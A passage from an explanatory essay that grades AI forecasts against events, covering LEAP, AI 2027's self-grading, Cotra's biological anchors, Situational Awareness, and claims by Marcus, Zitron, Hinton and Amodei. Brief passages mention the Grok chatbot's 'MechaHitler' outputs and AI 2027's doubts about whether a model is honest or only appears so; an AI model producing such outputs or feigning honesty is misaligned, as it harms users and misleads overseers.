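Some panel members had another reason for giving a low chance, and it may still prove right on a technicality. Under the Clay institute's rules, the prize can't be awarded until at least two years after a solution is published, and they thought that this alone made a "yes" by 2027 almost impossible. If they read LEAP's rules correctly, the question for 2027 will resolve as "no" and the median expert's 10% will earn an excellent score of 0.01. If the solution itself is enough, the same forecast will earn 0.81. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) has a similar difficulty, because it requires the AI system to work independently and the proof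 to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. As of June 2026 its median forecast was December 2035, based on only 17 forecasters. A judge who wants to know whether people foresaw the mathematics of 2026 should ask what they thought AI would be able to do, and ignore a good score that depends on the prize committee's timetable.

### Whether almost everyone underestimated AI

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, joined LEAP in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared its forecasts, his own among them, with events. He concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. In his ranking superforecasters and the public were furthest off and AI experts did better, while the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. These are the main questions he used:

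| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
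| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect |

Todd acknowledges several errors of his own. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He was also unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. METR and Epoch AI use the logarithm of the odds in their formulas. On that scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71 and a rise from 10% to 20% is a step of 0.81, but a rise from 10% to 12% is a step of only 0.20. Someone who sees a score rise by two points and expects two more will therefore soon forecast too low.

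The conclusion is well supported for the questions in the first three rows, and the results in mathematics strengthen it. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament and in Steinhardt's earlier test also underestimated AI's abilities, though they were mostly different people answering different questions. If forecasters had just been unlucky, some of these groups should have overestimated AI's abilities by a similar amount.

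"Almost everyone" is too broad, because the people who answered the AI Digest survey were close on most benchmarks for 2025. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year. Eight months later, with more information, Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026, which was still higher than most of the LEAP panel predicted. A self-selected group of enthusiasts therefore beat a carefully chosen panel on this test. They were partly lucky with the timing of o3, but even their forecasts from before o3 assumed a steep rise from 2%.

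Some older surveys don't fit the pattern either. In 2016, Grace's first survey asked 352 AI scientists about 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited it after the release of ChatGPT, and at first glance the scientists seemed to have got the pace "just right."

Todd has less evidence for his verdict on company leaders than for his other verdicts. The leaders did not answer the panel's questions, so anyone comparing them with the panel has to choose among their public statements, as collectors of predictions from the 1960s did. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, which did not happen in any ordinary sense. Amodei's prediction has another year to run. Todd also names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics,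 in July 2025. Schmidt deserves credit for that, but one correct prediction picked out after the event is little evidence of how good his other predictions are.

On the wider economy, by contrast, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This was an easier test because anyone who expected things to stay the same did well, as the no-change rule did in the 2022 tournament. Expecting little change worked less well for the use of AI at work. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 4%, about the same as the actual figure of 4.1% that LEAP gave for November 2024, so most forecasters had in effect predicted no growth.

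Forecasts of AI revenue can be far too low while forecasts of a small effect on GDP are right, because AI revenue is so much smaller than GDP. Revenue of $100 billion a year is less than a thousandth of the world economy. It could double again without a visible effect on the GDP figures, unless customers were gaining much more from AI than they paid for it.

AI use has spread quickly in mathematics, where work doesn't require manufacturing or regulatory approval. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics papers on a major preprint server acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In 6% of the August papers, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

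Forecasters who did well on benchmarks may not do well on these wider questions. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations by taking steadily rising graphs seriously, and that this method does not carry over to politics, the economy or culture. The AI Digest survey gives this some support. Its respondents did well on most benchmarks but overestimated threefold how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem.

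Forecasts about jobs are still unresolved. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past trends continued. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could push overall unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. His range ends in May 2030, the same year as the LEAP forecast.

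## AI 2027 and other detailed forecasts graded against events

A scenario is a forecast written as a story, with dated events and an explanation of how each leads to the next, so its author has to commit to an order. Members of a forecasting panel like LEAP answer each question separately, and can give probabilities for a rise in AI revenue and a rise in unemployment without saying which would come first or how one would affect the other. Readers can check a scenario's parts one at a time, and if events run late they can estimate how late.

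Scenarios rarely come with probabilities, so graders usually can't give them a Brier score, and asking whether the whole story came true is unfair. If a story has twenty independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, sixteen will be right on average, but the chance that all twenty are right is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Graders can learn more by asking whether the important details were right and whether the errors mostly went in one direction.

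### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 looks like", a blog post describing how he expected AI to develop over the next five years. The blogger Scott Alexander graded it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He joked that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then listed exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He had also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen.

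Both wrong dates were too late, one by more than a year and the other by about three years. Alexander was not a neutral judge, because he was introducing a new scenario he had written with Kokotajlo and three other people.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, is a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its rivals. In 2025, AI agents are impressive but unreliable. In early 2026, AI takes over much of the coding at OpenBrain, and in mid-2026 the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together. During 2027, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence. The story then splits into two endings, one more hopeful than the other. The team wrote it one period at a time, then threw the draft away and did it again. They said their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that the story was not a recommendation.

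### The first grading

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which graded fifteen numerical predictions by "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means the real world moved as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, a gain of 13 points. The best real score by then was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points. Dividing the real gain by the predicted one gives a pace of 0.19 times the scenario's.

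The estimated pace depends on the date of the comparison. By the end of 2025 the best score was 80.9%, a gain of 8.9 points. If the forecast gain of 13 points was due within four months and the actual gain of 8.9 points took nine, progress ran at (8.9 ÷ 13) × (4 ÷ 9), or 0.30, of the forecast pace. That is still slow, but it is more than 1.5 times the summer figure.

These were some of the other results:

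| Quantity | In the scenario | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.44 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Two versions of the forecast | – | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Speed-up of AI software research due to AI | – | – | 0.17 |
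| Computing power | – | Mostly as predicted | Near 1 |

The time horizon forecast has two grades because the graph the team shared in April 2025 contained an error. Progress was slightly ahead of a corrected version of the forecast but well behind the line on the graph. The first grade is for judging what the team's model implied, and the second is for judging what the team told readers.

The group's headline estimate was that progress had run at roughly 65% of the forecast pace. It sorted the predictions into categories, averaged each category, and then combined them, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Taken directly, the fifteen predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, where progress was close to the forecast. If all seven were at exactly 100%, the other eight must have averaged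 about 53% to produce a mean of 75%. The group reasoned that computing power is a less direct sign of progress than what AI can do with it.

That reasoning is sensible, and the group chose the less flattering number. But it had not fixed the weights in advance, so a different grader could have reported anything from 58% to 84% without making a mistake. The group published a spreadsheet of its predictions and verdicts, so others can recalculate the result.

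### The argument over the worst grade

The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the headline gave too much weight to benchmarks and data centres. It said the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up its own development (the item with a pace of 17%), because the events of 2027 depend on it.

Kokotajlo replied that the grade was harsh. In early 2025 the team had overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers. It had since lowered that estimate, but the grade still compared the new figure with the old starting point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team had predicted a rise from 1.20 to 1.50, meaning that AI would go from making research 20% faster to 50% faster, and later concluded that the true rise was from 1.05 to 1.25. AI's contribution then rose by 0.20 instead of 0.30, which is 67% of the predicted pace. Measured from the old starting point,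 the rise is only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted pace.

Both figures would be correct, but they measure different mistakes. The lower one includes the team's misjudgement of the present as well as its forecast, and it is fair to count both against the scenario. But it would be wrong to conclude that AI's contribution was growing only a sixth as fast as expected. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, misstated the figure in the same discussion, writing that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, which would be 83% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts corrected its article after the two authors commented. The article had also quoted Kokotajlo's admission that AI propaganda had been less effective than feared as if it were about AI 2027, when he meant his 2021 scenario.

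The disagreement matters because the group uses the grade to forecast. It writes a detailed scenario, waits, estimates how fast the world is moving compared with the story, and stretches or shrinks the remaining dates to match. The scenario's takeoff begins at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the expected pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start of the takeoff to around December 2027. Likewise, the end of 2027 becomes mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

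This assumes that the rest of the story will unfold in the same way at a different speed. One reader of Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 is two stories, fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a huge break, and that being right about the first is weak evidence for the second. That seems mostly right. The scenario's expectations for revenue and test scores in 2025 could be similar to those of many people who reject its conclusions. Lifland thinks evidence that distinguishes the two views will appear before the break, but that it will need careful interpretation.

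The group also graded the story's descriptions and judged most of them on pace. As predicted, agents struggled to find widespread use as personal assistants, and coding agents became popular. The race between the top American companies was closer than predicted, with a lead of up to two months instead of three to nine. The scenario also predicted that 2025 would have no further chatbot incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The group listed the case in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" as a possible counterexample, but a footnote in the scenario had excluded behaviour that users prompted, and users had partly prompted Grok's.

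Some passages were already true when the scenario came out, such as those on how companies train models to follow a written specification. The group admitted that this had been "an easy one". Such passages help readers follow the story, but they shouldn't count towards its accuracy.

### How the authors' forecasts moved

The authors became less confident of fast progress during 2025, then more confident again. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI that the company would rather keep than its whole research staff, even if those people were the best in the world. These are Kokotajlo's median dates.

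| Date of forecast | Automated coder | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 2029 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | – | 2027 |

The April figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). For August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave three quite different dates for the automated coder, including Halstead's median of January 2029 and Lifland's of January 2030.

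They used three methods in August, based on time horizons, company revenue and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. A simple version of the third assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If it doubles every *d* months, the wait is

*d* × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months. An automated coder would then take 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21, months to arrive, which gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which he derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would arrive in November 2027. The method therefore depends heavily on how well engineers can judge their own speed, and the authors suspected that Anthropic's staff overestimate theirs.

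Kokotajlo was slightly more confident because the three methods agreed closely. This was a weak reason, since he had guessed the inputs to all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose their inputs. They tried not to look at the results first, though Lifland had seen what the simplified model produced before he chose his inputs.

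In the same update, the group regraded progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's predicted pace, up from 65%. Revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction since February, and valuations had caught up by spring. But the group had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, which had scored poorly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Dropping out-of-date items is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but it means that the rise from 65% to 70–90% doesn't measure acceleration alone.

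The worst miss in August was on how prominent AI is in the public mind, where the group's chosen survey showed no increase. The group wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. It may be right, but anyone grading their own work will be tempted to make such adjustments only for the failures. The group did concede, however, that the section titled "China Wakes Up" had not come true.

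The forecasts changed sharply in November. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the biggest influence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

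They calculated that this put the real world five months ahead of AI 2027. In February they had given AI's contribution to research their lowest grade, and nine months later a closely related measure was ahead of schedule. The scenario's speed-up of 1.9 by the end of 2026 covered only software research, whereas METR's 1.7 covers progress as a whole, including progress from more chips. If software research normally produced half of all progress, AI would have to make it 2.4 times as fast, more than the scenario's 1.9, to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

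All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. Most of the simple extrapolations they tried pointed to the second half of 2027, although one based on staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Their main model gave February 2027 after they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate.

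This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of the methods rely on evidence from one company and several use the same METR estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. The authors also wrote quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and could not say with confidence why their August model had failed. They did show their working, and they disclosed that their own model had assigned a probability of under 4% to what METR then reported.

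### "Most likely" and other ambiguous wording

In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, its authors explained that in April 2025 their modal (single most likely) year for superhuman AI had been 2027, and their medians had been somewhat later. They added the note because readers could easily take the title to mean that they had expected superhuman AI by the end of 2027.

The most likely year can fall well before the median. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 17% to 2028, 12% to 2029, and the rest to later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is 25%, and the median falls in 2029. When the scenario came out, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. He suggested thinking of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means there is roughly a one in five chance that events move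 at least that fast.

On that reading, the authors should have expected a pace somewhat below 1, so such a pace counts against the story but hardly against their beliefs. Yet they had also called the story their "best guess", so readers had good reason to take it as their central forecast. In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said that the team had tried to write what was most likely on the main points, and that "we could debate" whether this meant the median or the mode. This ambiguity lets the authors claim credit if 2027 turns out to be right and point to their later medians if it does not.

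Publishing probabilities alongside a scenario can largely solve this problem. On the AI 2027 website, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gave a substantial chance, but not a certainty, of superhuman coders arriving in 2027. Dated notes on the page mark later changes to the model. Anyone judging the forecast can consult this technical supplement, though few people who hear about the scenario will read it.

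The supplement also helps show how quickly a verdict can go out of date. In April 2025, Lifland's own median for the arrival of superhuman coders was 2030, two years later than his model's, because he distrusted the model. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had made this adjustment, since 2030 now looked more accurate. But three months later he expected AI to replace entire research teams in 2027.

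Vague wording causes a similar problem. In the scenario, companies "frequently" update models that have supposedly finished training. The group counted this as correct because companies were releasing new versions more often. One reader had understood it to mean models that learn from the news every day or week, and gave it a B or B minus. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo replied that continual learning doesn't appear in the story until early 2027. His answer is consistent with the text, but without a definition of "frequently", the prediction will be right under most outcomes. The scenario's doubts about whether a model is honest or only appears to be are harder still to grade, because the researchers in the story lack the tools to find out.

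### The biological anchors report

AI 2027 tended to expect too much too soon, at least until November, while most of the forecasters Todd compared expected too little. The most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report known as "biological anchors", also expected too little. Its forecast for the arrival of AGI centred on the 2050s. The report was a mathematical model rather than a story, but readers can check it in parts too, because Cotra published all her assumptions.

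Her model first estimated how much computation developers would need to train such a system. For this she took a weighted average of several guesses, called "anchors", including one based on the computation in a human brain. The model then estimated when developers would have that much computation, based on their spending, the price of computation, and algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed for the same result.

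In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander compared these assumptions with later measurements by Epoch AI. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computation, so she had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. But she had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, she expected effective computation, which counts both hardware and algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

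Alexander describes the gap that the model had to cross as about twelve orders of magnitude (a factor of 10¹²). By a rough calculation, crossing it takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year (12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6) and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the algorithmic figure, from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, gives total growth of 8.3-fold a year and shortens the time to about 13 years, so that one assumption accounts for most of the difference. (Cotra's full model let growth rates change over time, which is one reason its answer was later than this calculation gives.) *Takeoff speeds update* put newer figures into a successor to her model, by the researcher Tom Davidson, and moved its date for full automation of the economy to around 2030.

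Readers in 2020 could have seen that algorithmic progress was the weak point, because Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research" on it and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Her main source was a study of how fast the computation needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition program, fell between 2012 and 2019. It had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because she thought progress on a narrow test would overstate progress towards AGI. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

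Some readers think Alexander was too kind to Cotra's report. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the method was at fault and that the report should be judged by its wrong answer. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel, but it fails if one guess has nothing to do with reality. One of Cotra's anchors was all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution, over 90% of which came from nematode worms. The essay considers this a sign that the whole process was no longer connected to its subject. It considers Eliezer Yudkowsky's critique better. He thought that nobody could get a good date out of such guesses and that AGI would probably come sooner.

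Alexander replies that the strange anchors made little difference, because the highest and lowest cancelled out and the remaining one gave nearly the same date. This defends the report's average better than its range, which gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had criticized the model for using single fixed values for uncertain quantities, including algorithmic efficiency. Allowing for a wide range of algorithmic progress would have given early dates more weight, even with the same central guess.

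In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a reader suggested another possible explanation for the late date. Social pressure may have determined it, so that Cotra would have adjusted something else if she had started with the right figure for algorithms. Alexander looked into this and thought it unlikely, because she had very little research to choose from. The reader pointed out that Cotra later shortened her forecast through about five other changes, so she had room to adjust it. The published model can't settle this because it includes only the assumptions she made, not the ones she would have made if the result had looked absurd.

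It is also too early to say that the report's main forecast was wrong, even though its figure for algorithms was. AGI had not arrived by early 2026, so Alexander compared the report's forecast of the 2050s with what forecasters expected at that time. The three growth rates are a firmer basis for judging the report because they have been measured.

### The "Situational Awareness" scorecard

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a long essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In mid-2026 a reader graded eight of its main predictions. Three were on track, including a huge rise in investment. One was wrong, two were open, and two were about events too far off to grade.

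The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade, leaving American companies with a lasting advantage from their secret methods. The grader estimated that Chinese models anyone could download were only three to six months behind the best private ones, and much cheaper. The grader read the prediction broadly because Aschenbrenner's case for guarding the labs' secrets assumed that secrecy would deny rivals the technology. If rivals can download something nearly as good a few months later, secrecy only delays them. On a narrower reading, Aschenbrenner was right, since the very best models were still private.

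The broad reading is fairer to the essay's argument, but under the narrow one the scorecard would have had four predictions on track and none wrong. A commenter agreed that the prediction had missed, but not clearly, since investors were still betting heavily on private models. The grader agreed that the margin was not huge.

The scorecard has other limits, most of which the grader disclosed. Claude did much of the research and drafting, and the grader runs a website that promotes the results. Concrete predictions were the easiest to grade, so strategic claims that may matter more got less attention. But the grader published rules for changing each verdict. For example, the verdict on open models will return to "open" (unresolved) if those models fall more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row.

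## Scorecards for named commentators and companies

The reader who graded Aschenbrenner's essay decided which eight predictions to grade and what counted as being on track. Anyone scoring a commentator or a company has to make the same two choices, which can largely determine the result. Forecasters and their opponents are both tempted to count only the claims that support their side. Scorecards would be better if forecasters published a full list of predictions in advance and someone with no stake in the result graded it, but few AI scorecards work this way.

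### Forecasters who grade themselves

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later, the team grades each one as a hit, a partial or a miss and explains why. The team promises never to edit the original wording. Of the 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses.

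The success rate is 48% if partials count as misses, 57% if they count as half a hit, and 67% if they count as full hits. This choice matters more for recent forecasts, since 5 of the 10 from 2025 were partials, compared with 8 of the first 59. Only 2 of the 10 from 2025 were outright hits. The team advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion" because it grades its own forecasts.

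These percentages don't show how good the forecasts were, because they don't account for difficulty. The team argues that most of the forecasts were about unlikely events, such as the collapse of one particular acquisition. If well-informed outsiders would have given each forecast a 20% chance, about 14 of the 69 should have come true, and the 33 that did would be an excellent result. At 50%, 33 is about what guessing would produce. Nobody collected such estimates from outsiders, and the team gave no probabilities of its own.

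The team is strict about dates. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019 and did not change the mark after chips became central to American export controls in 2022. Its breakdown by topic is less useful. Only four forecasts were about geopolitics, so changing one miss to a hit would raise that score from 38% to 63%.

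Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the "biological anchors" report, does give probabilities. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she named five pairs of tasks that she was fairly sure AI could not yet do. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing each harder one. In August she scored them early, with help from Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. These are her verdicts from Planned Obsolescence (2026):

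| Area | Easier task | Status in August | Harder task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
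| Making games | Make a two-hour visual novel of poor commercial quality | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as a classic | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Because Cotra paired easier tasks with harder ones, the results can show that she expected either too much progress or too little. Her probabilities imply that AI will complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By August it had definitely completed two tasks, probably a third, and arguably the mathematics paper. She concluded that progress through the tasks was 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her figure is more an impression than a measurement, because she gave each task a single deadline and did not predict when during the year AI would complete it.

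Her post also shows that even carefully worded predictions are hard to grade. AI systems had proved or disproved more than a dozen open conjectures, but several people told her that these systems could not have explained their work well enough to write the paper. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, so she called the prediction beaten "in spirit". The August post describes the harder game task as matching a top player who has had 50 hours of practice, whereas the copy of the January post on the Effective Altruism Forum mentions no number of hours. The verdict was the same either way, since AI was far below both standards. She also writes that the Pokémon item has been "falsified", meaning that AI did it. A hurried reader would think that her forecast had failed, when it had succeeded.

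The two AI graders' answers needed checking. Fable's first answer was that AI had made the four-minute story, but when Cotra asked for examples, she got simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Fable also answered that an AI had probably organised a child's party without anyone reporting it. Sol disagreed, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer.

Some self-grading is much looser. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of current AI, wrote in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason* that every one of his 25 predictions for 2025 "still seems to be on track". Months of the year remained, so this did not mean they had come true. He also noted that GPT-5 was not out yet; OpenAI released it that August.

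Marcus claimed that all seven of his predictions for 2024 were correct. A critic he had invited to check this reversed each prediction and asked which version fitted the year better. This method works well on "7-10 GPT-4 level models", whose opposite is fewer than seven or more than ten, but badly on "modest lasting corporate adoption". The opposite of that could be almost no adoption or a great deal, and Marcus had not said how much adoption counts as modest.

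### Graders who choose the claims

In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Dan Luu, a software engineer who writes essays on technology, graded predictions by the writer Ed Zitron. He picked Zitron because he was the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had come across. One example is a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and argued that the big technology firms were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow.

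Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and was 30% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Google's parent company grew 15% in 2025 and Microsoft 17%, and both grew faster in early 2026. These figures are strong evidence against the claim about growth. Luu concedes that someone could still say Meta is dying, since Zitron gave no date for its death.

Luu also graded the reasoning. Zitron cited a fall in Facebook's users as one sign that Meta was in decline. The numbers seemed to come from an outside firm's estimates, which Luu considers too inaccurate for this purpose, and Meta's own figures showed no sustained fall. Grading the reasons separately is useful because, as Luu points out, a person could have an equally bad record with sensible reasons, or be right every time for bad ones.

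According to Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, Luu found one wrong prediction after another and compared Zitron to mediocre futurists. Luu's disclosures included ordinary index funds, a few start-up investments, and a failed interview at an AI lab. He had argued since 2015 that people underestimate how many jobs AI can do. Readers can allow for these possible biases, but they still depend on Luu to choose which claims to assess.

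Two websites go further in choosing claims for effect. They are good examples of how the choice of claims can produce a result, but neither is a reliable guide to how accurate AI forecasters are.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". Of the eleven it listed on 4 September, five were settled, one as a hit and four as misses. Predictions usually attract attention by being extreme, so a low success rate is to be expected. Predictions with early deadlines are also settled first. A claim that AI would surpass every human by the end of 2025 has already failed, but it is too early to grade the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away. If the three forecasts that the site marked "on track" all come true, the success rate will rise from one in five to four in eight.

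The Ledger's one hit is odd too. It credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting, in a bet against the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In their published exchange, Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano put it at about 8%. Yudkowsky was closer, but at 16% he still thought an AI probably would not win gold by then.

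Patrick Grady started the other site, according to The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions*. He describes its purpose as "neither ridicule nor vindication", though its web address plays on the boy who cried wolf. The site includes predictions that had not come true by their stated date and prominent ones that are still open, according to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions' *Methodology & scope*. It has no category for predictions that came true, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from it.

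Some entries in the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) also don't meet its rules, which require a specific year or a short window. The archive gives 2021 as the deadline for a remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had said only "either now or in the near future". It counts Mark Zuckerberg's "one of our goals for the next five to ten years" as a failed prediction. It also includes the *Life* quotation that Minsky denied, without mentioning his denial.

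### Hinton on radiologists

Both sites list Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, and Marcus's *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* presents it as an example of hype. Hinton said that people "should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning was plainly "going to do better than radiologists" within five years. He added that it might take ten, which most people who quote him leave out.

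The remark contains a forecast about how well software would do and a piece of advice about training doctors. The Ledger graded neither of these exactly. Under its rule, Hinton was right if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, with falling demand or numbers, and wrong if their numbers kept growing. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, so he failed. The Archive gives the same reason. (The figure that the Ledger displays most prominently, growth of 25.7%, is a projection for 2023 to 2055, although the page labels it as a measurement.)

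The number of radiologists is good evidence for judging the advice but poor evidence for judging the forecast. If medical schools had followed the advice, the present shortage would be worse. But software can be better than a doctor at reading a scan while hospitals go on hiring doctors for their other work. By 2021 some programs had matched or beaten radiologists in published tests of a single task, such as finding breast cancer on mammograms, but none could take over the whole job of interpreting whatever scan came in.

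Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had been thinking only of image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. His account is mostly fair, but nothing in the quoted sentence limits it to image analysis, and someone choosing a career in 2016 would have needed to know about that limit. He was right about the direction, but five years was too soon for AI to do anything like a radiologist's whole job, and his claim was far too broad.

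The Ledger checks its verdicts by having two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, reach their own without seeing the site's, and both agreed with this one. Their agreement is weak evidence that the verdict is right, because if they applied the site's rule, they would reach the same answer whether or not the rule matched what Hinton said.

### Amodei on 90% of code

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made his best-known forecast in March 2025, while answering a question about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute. He said that the world was not far from having AI write 90% of code, and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to decide what an application should do, how to design it and whether it was secure.

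Within days, a photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) omitted the hedge and had Amodei saying that AI would be writing all code by the same time next year. The deadline also changed. Ten months later, Fortune (2026) gave it as six to nine months, which would move the end of the period from September to December 2025.

These are the main estimates of how much code AI was writing:

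| When | Who estimated it | Share of code written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" at Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | About 50% of the code that Anthropic kept, and 90% on a minority of teams |
| January 2026 | An Anthropic spokesperson | 70% to 90% across the company |
| January 2026 | A study in *Science* | About 29% of Python functions by Americans on GitHub, a site where programmers share code |
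| January 2026 | *Fortune* | 20% to 40% at most other businesses |

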